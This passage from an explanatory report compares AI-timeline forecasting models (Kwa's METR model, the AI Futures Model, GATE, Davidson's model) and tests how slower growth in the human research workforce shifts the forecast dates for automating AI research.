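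The labour share has surprisingly little effect on the forecast date of 99% automation. Raising it from 0.12 to 0.35, with the other inputs at their midpoints, brings the date forward only from March 2033 to December 2032. This is because effective labour and compute grow at similar rates, so shifting weight from one to the other changes total research effort very little. With every input at its midpoint, effective labour grows about 3-fold in 2026 and compute grows 2.6-fold. In 2029, after hiring slows, effective labour grows 2.1-fold and compute grows 2-fold.

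This test covers only how much labour matters. Every run used the same growth path for L, so Kwa's results don't show what an earlier hiring slowdown would do.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its larger model in December 2025. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is easier to reach than Kwa's because coding is only part of research, so the dates from the two models aren't directly comparable.

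The model's inputs are projections of the leading company's compute and human labour decades into the future. People and AI systems divide up the coding tasks. AI's strong performance on some tasks makes up only slightly for slow work on the rest, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about a third.

The model then penalises parallel work by raising total coding labour to a power of about 0.5, so a company with a quarter of the expected coding labour would still do about half the expected work. This softens the effect of a hiring slowdown before the model accounts for compute.

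Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. The elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.87, so they are slight complements, and extra coding labour eventually stops helping. The team is very unsure how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, and its 90% range runs from 2-fold to 201-fold.

The last factor is research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, now estimates that the best researchers get about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. In the model, AI systems replace the people whose taste is worse than theirs, which raises the average taste. Once the AI systems' taste matches that of the best human researchers, the number of human researchers no longer matters.

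**How the labour series affects the dates.** In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that the model has both compute and human labour growing more slowly in later years. If automation doesn't arrive in the next few years, progress towards it slows, and the later forecast dates for it are spread over decades.

The team's new model forecast a similar coding milestone up to five years later than its previous model did. Lower projections for compute and staff together accounted for about one of those years. The lower staff projections alone must account for less than that, and probably much less, given how these models weight compute.

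The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts twice in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that AI time horizons were doubling faster than the two had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

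The second revision, in mid-2026, moved the dates slightly earlier again, but the larger change was to the method. Time horizons had been a shaky basis for the forecast because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Kwa points out that one assumption about how fast time horizons grow could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The revision therefore added two other ways to set the milestone, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates.

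A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2x now, its doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives around spring 2028. This version does not include human headcount. If part of the recent rise in uplift came from rapid hiring, for example of engineers who build tools for AI agents, a hiring slowdown would delay the milestone, and the formula would not account for that delay.

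The same update corrected two weaknesses in the full model:

- It now includes the time needed to train a new model before the company can benefit from better software. This makes very fast acceleration less likely, for the same reason that Ord gives.
- It no longer treats the current pace of progress as what people would have achieved alone. AI already contributes to that pace, so the old version partly counted AI's help twice and gave dates that were too early.

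The authors did not update the labour and compute series. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, calls them "somewhat rough" and notes that they date from December 2025. He now expects more spending on AI infrastructure, which would move the forecast dates earlier. The series also predate Anthropic's rapid hiring in 2026.

Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model's figures were 70% and nearly 90%, which Halstead thought too confident. All the authors' forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown by companies or governments would make the actual dates later.

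### GATE and Davidson's earlier model

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of AI and the whole economy. One part turns investment in AI into effective compute, a second turns effective compute into automated work, and a third calculates the effect on output, consumption and further investment. That investment feeds back into the first part, a loop Epoch AI calls the core of the model.

GATE represents research labour through investment in hardware and software research, not as a headcount. Further progress requires more investment as technology improves, and adjustment costs penalise sudden increases in spending. To model a shortage of researchers, a forecaster would have to reduce the amount of research each dollar buys. Using investment instead of headcount is reasonable if money limits hiring, but it can hide a shortage of people. In biomedicine, for example, doubling the budget attracted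 only 17% more grant applicants.

GATE separates two forms of automation, one in which AI becomes able to do more kinds of task and one in which there are more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do.

With its median settings, GATE projects AGI in 2034, but Epoch AI warns that the model's exact numbers are much less reliable than its broad patterns. Epoch AI recommends changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists.

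GATE builds on an earlier model by Tom Davidson, published by Open Philanthropy. Davidson first estimates how much compute would be enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. In the model, research then makes chips and algorithms more efficient, which makes that target easier to reach. Human research, investment and AI labour all contribute to this progress, and AI takes over research tasks as effective compute grows.

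Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating those figures moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. None of that shift of around ten years came from new evidence about how many people do research.

| Model | Human research labour | AI research labour |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, METR | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | Takes over a growing share of tasks |
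| AI Futures Project | A series whose growth slows, with a penalty for parallel work | Takes over coding, then research taste |
| *GATE* | Part of research investment | Takes over a growing share of tasks |
| Davidson, Open Philanthropy | Human research and investment | Takes over a growing share of tasks |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | None, since compute is the only research input | None |

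### Three paths for the human workforce

Kwa's equations are simple enough to rerun with other assumptions about hiring. The next calculation compares three paths, all starting in January 2026 with a workforce that doubles every year. In the first, the workforce keeps doubling every year. In the second, which is Kwa's own, growth slows to 10% a year in January 2029. In the third, the workforce stops growing in January 2027.

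Compute follows Kwa's path in all three. It grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then about 2-fold a year, with the growth rate slowly falling after 2030. Kwa gives no separate rate for 2029, so the calculation uses 2-fold. All other inputs are at their midpoints.

| Human workforce | Size in January 2029 (January 2026 = 1) | AI can do 99% of research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year throughout | 8 | October 2032 |
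| Slows to 10% a year in 2029 | 8 | February 2033 |
| Stops growing in 2027 | 2 | June 2033 |

The middle path gives a date a few months later than Kwa's median, so single midpoint values reproduce the full simulation reasonably well. Ending all growth in the human workforce two years early delays 99% automation by only four months, or eight months compared with a workforce that doubles forever.

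The effect is small because α is only 0.21 at the midpoints. With the same compute, software and automation, a workforce a quarter as large still produces 75% as much research. Compute also keeps growing, and automation raises the effective labour of each remaining person from 1.6 researchers in January 2026 to about eight by January 2029.

Kwa's path probably overstates current hiring. If frontier companies have 10,000 researchers in January 2027, doubling every year would give them 40,000 by January 2029. A path closer to the earlier examples, with 40% growth a year until 2031 and 10% afterwards, gives 99% automation in late March 2033. That is only about two months later than on Kwa's path, although the workforce is about a third as large in January 2029.

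When the workforce stops growing matters more to a forecast than whether it stops. In the next table, the workforce doubles every year and then stops growing completely at different dates.

| Growth stops in January | Delay compared with doubling forever |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 months |
| 2029 | 4 to 5 months |
| 2031 | About 1 month |

An early plateau slows progress more than a late one because the shortfall in researchers adds up for longer before AI can do nearly all the work. The lost progress also compounds, since slower software improvement leaves less effective compute and so less automation, which slows software improvement further. In these runs, AI can already do about 97% of the tasks by January 2031, so a plateau that begins then has less than two years to slow progress.

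In Kwa's equations, halving the human workforce lowers research output by 14% whether f is 0.4 or 0.99, because people still have to do the tasks that AI can't. So the difference doesn't come from people mattering less once AI does most of the work. In the AI Futures Model, AI eventually does everything, and a late plateau in the human workforce would then slow progress even less.

**When the hiring path matters.** The result changes under other parameter values. The first row below assumes that better models quickly lead to more automation, with 1/v at 2.1 and β at 0.4. The third row assumes slow automation, with 1/v at 3.6, and a labour share at the top of Kwa's range. The fourth keeps those values but raises β to 0.9.

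| Parameters | Never slows | Slows in 2029 | Stops in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast automation, low β | May 2029 | May 2029 | July 2029 |
| Midpoints | October 2032 | February 2033 | June 2033 |
| Slow automation, high labour share | Late 2034 | Late 2035 | Mid-2036 |
| The same with high β | Early 2037 | Mid-2038 | Early 2039 |

If automation comes quickly, the date is almost the same on every path, because the workforce doesn't have time to fall far behind before AI takes over the work. If automation comes slowly and labour has a high share, the gap between the first and last paths grows to about two years.

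However, the "never slows" column is not believable in the last two rows. Doubling every year from 10,000 researchers in January 2027 would give more than 2 million by late 2034, several times the estimated number of people who publish on AI. It is fairer to compare growth slowing in 2029 with growth stopping in 2027, which gives a gap of about nine months in both rows.

Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In the third row, whether 99% automation arrives before or after 2036 depends on the hiring path, but this happens only with a particular combination of parameters. With faster automation, it arrives before 2036 on every path, unless β is also high, in which case it arrives after 2036 on every path.

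The labour share also matters more than Kwa's sensitivity analysis suggests. With the other inputs at their midpoints, stopping growth in 2027 instead of slowing it in 2029 sets progress back by about two months at a labour share of 0.12 and seven months at 0.35. The earlier compute examples used a share of one-third, near the top of that range, and in them a ceiling on researchers sets progress back by between half a year and a year by 2036, so the two approaches agree fairly well.

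All of this assumes that compute keeps growing. Kwa's definition of a wall includes slower growth in both compute and human labour around 2030, no new breakthroughs in model design, and companies finding nothing new to spend resources on. In the model, growth in human labour already slows in 2029 and automation still reaches 99%, so slower hiring alone would not be a wall. A loss of investor confidence could slow hiring and compute growth together, which would make the delay much longer than in the tables.

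### Checking a published forecast

A reader can find most of the problems in a forecast's treatment of labour with five questions.

1. Which workforce does it count? Kwa's L is the human labour that goes into AI development, but the research note doesn't tie it to a particular company or headcount. Doubling every year is close to the guess for Anthropic's research staff, and much faster than the recent 50% growth in OpenAI's total staff. A forecast should use the same workforce to estimate its parameters and to project future progress.

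2. What growth path does it assume? The first things to look for are the year in which growth slows and the rate afterwards. Converting the path into a number of people is a good test of whether it is plausible. With 10,000 researchers at the start of 2027, Kwa's path gives 40,000 in 2029 and about 78,000 in 2036. The second figure is above the middle ceiling of 59,000 estimated earlier, but well below the highest one of 195,000.

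3. Which λ and β does it use, and do they fit current progress? At Kwa's midpoints, the growth of effective labour and compute in 2026 can sustain software growth of about 4-fold a year, slightly below the 5-fold starting rate. If β were 1, the same inputs would support only about 2.4-fold growth, so the forecast would begin with a sharp slowdown. At a β of 0.3 they would support about 20-fold growth, and progress would accelerate at once. A forecaster who picks a value near either end should explain why the present rate is so far from what the model can sustain.

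4. Does it count automation twice? The AI Futures Project found a version of this error in its own model. Kwa avoids it by setting the starting rate of progress to the rate in January 2026, which already includes AI's help, so only later automation adds to it. Kwa thought a test on data from before 2026 was not feasible, because AI had automated so little research by then. The model's predictions for 2026 can now be tested, though. At the midpoints, f should have reached about 0.5 by August, when the share of research and development work that AI completed at Anthropic was 26%. The two measures aren't identical, but the difference suggests that the model may be automating research too quickly.

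5. Did the forecaster test slow growth? Varying the labour share or the labour exponent is not enough, because it leaves the growth path unchanged. The test is to stop human hiring at least two years earlier than in the main forecast and run the model again, once with compute as before and once with slower compute growth. If the date moves by a few months, the hiring assumption matters less than the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose medians for the same milestone were two years apart in the spring of 2026. If it moves by several years, the forecast depends on hiring, and the forecaster needs to show where the researchers would come from.
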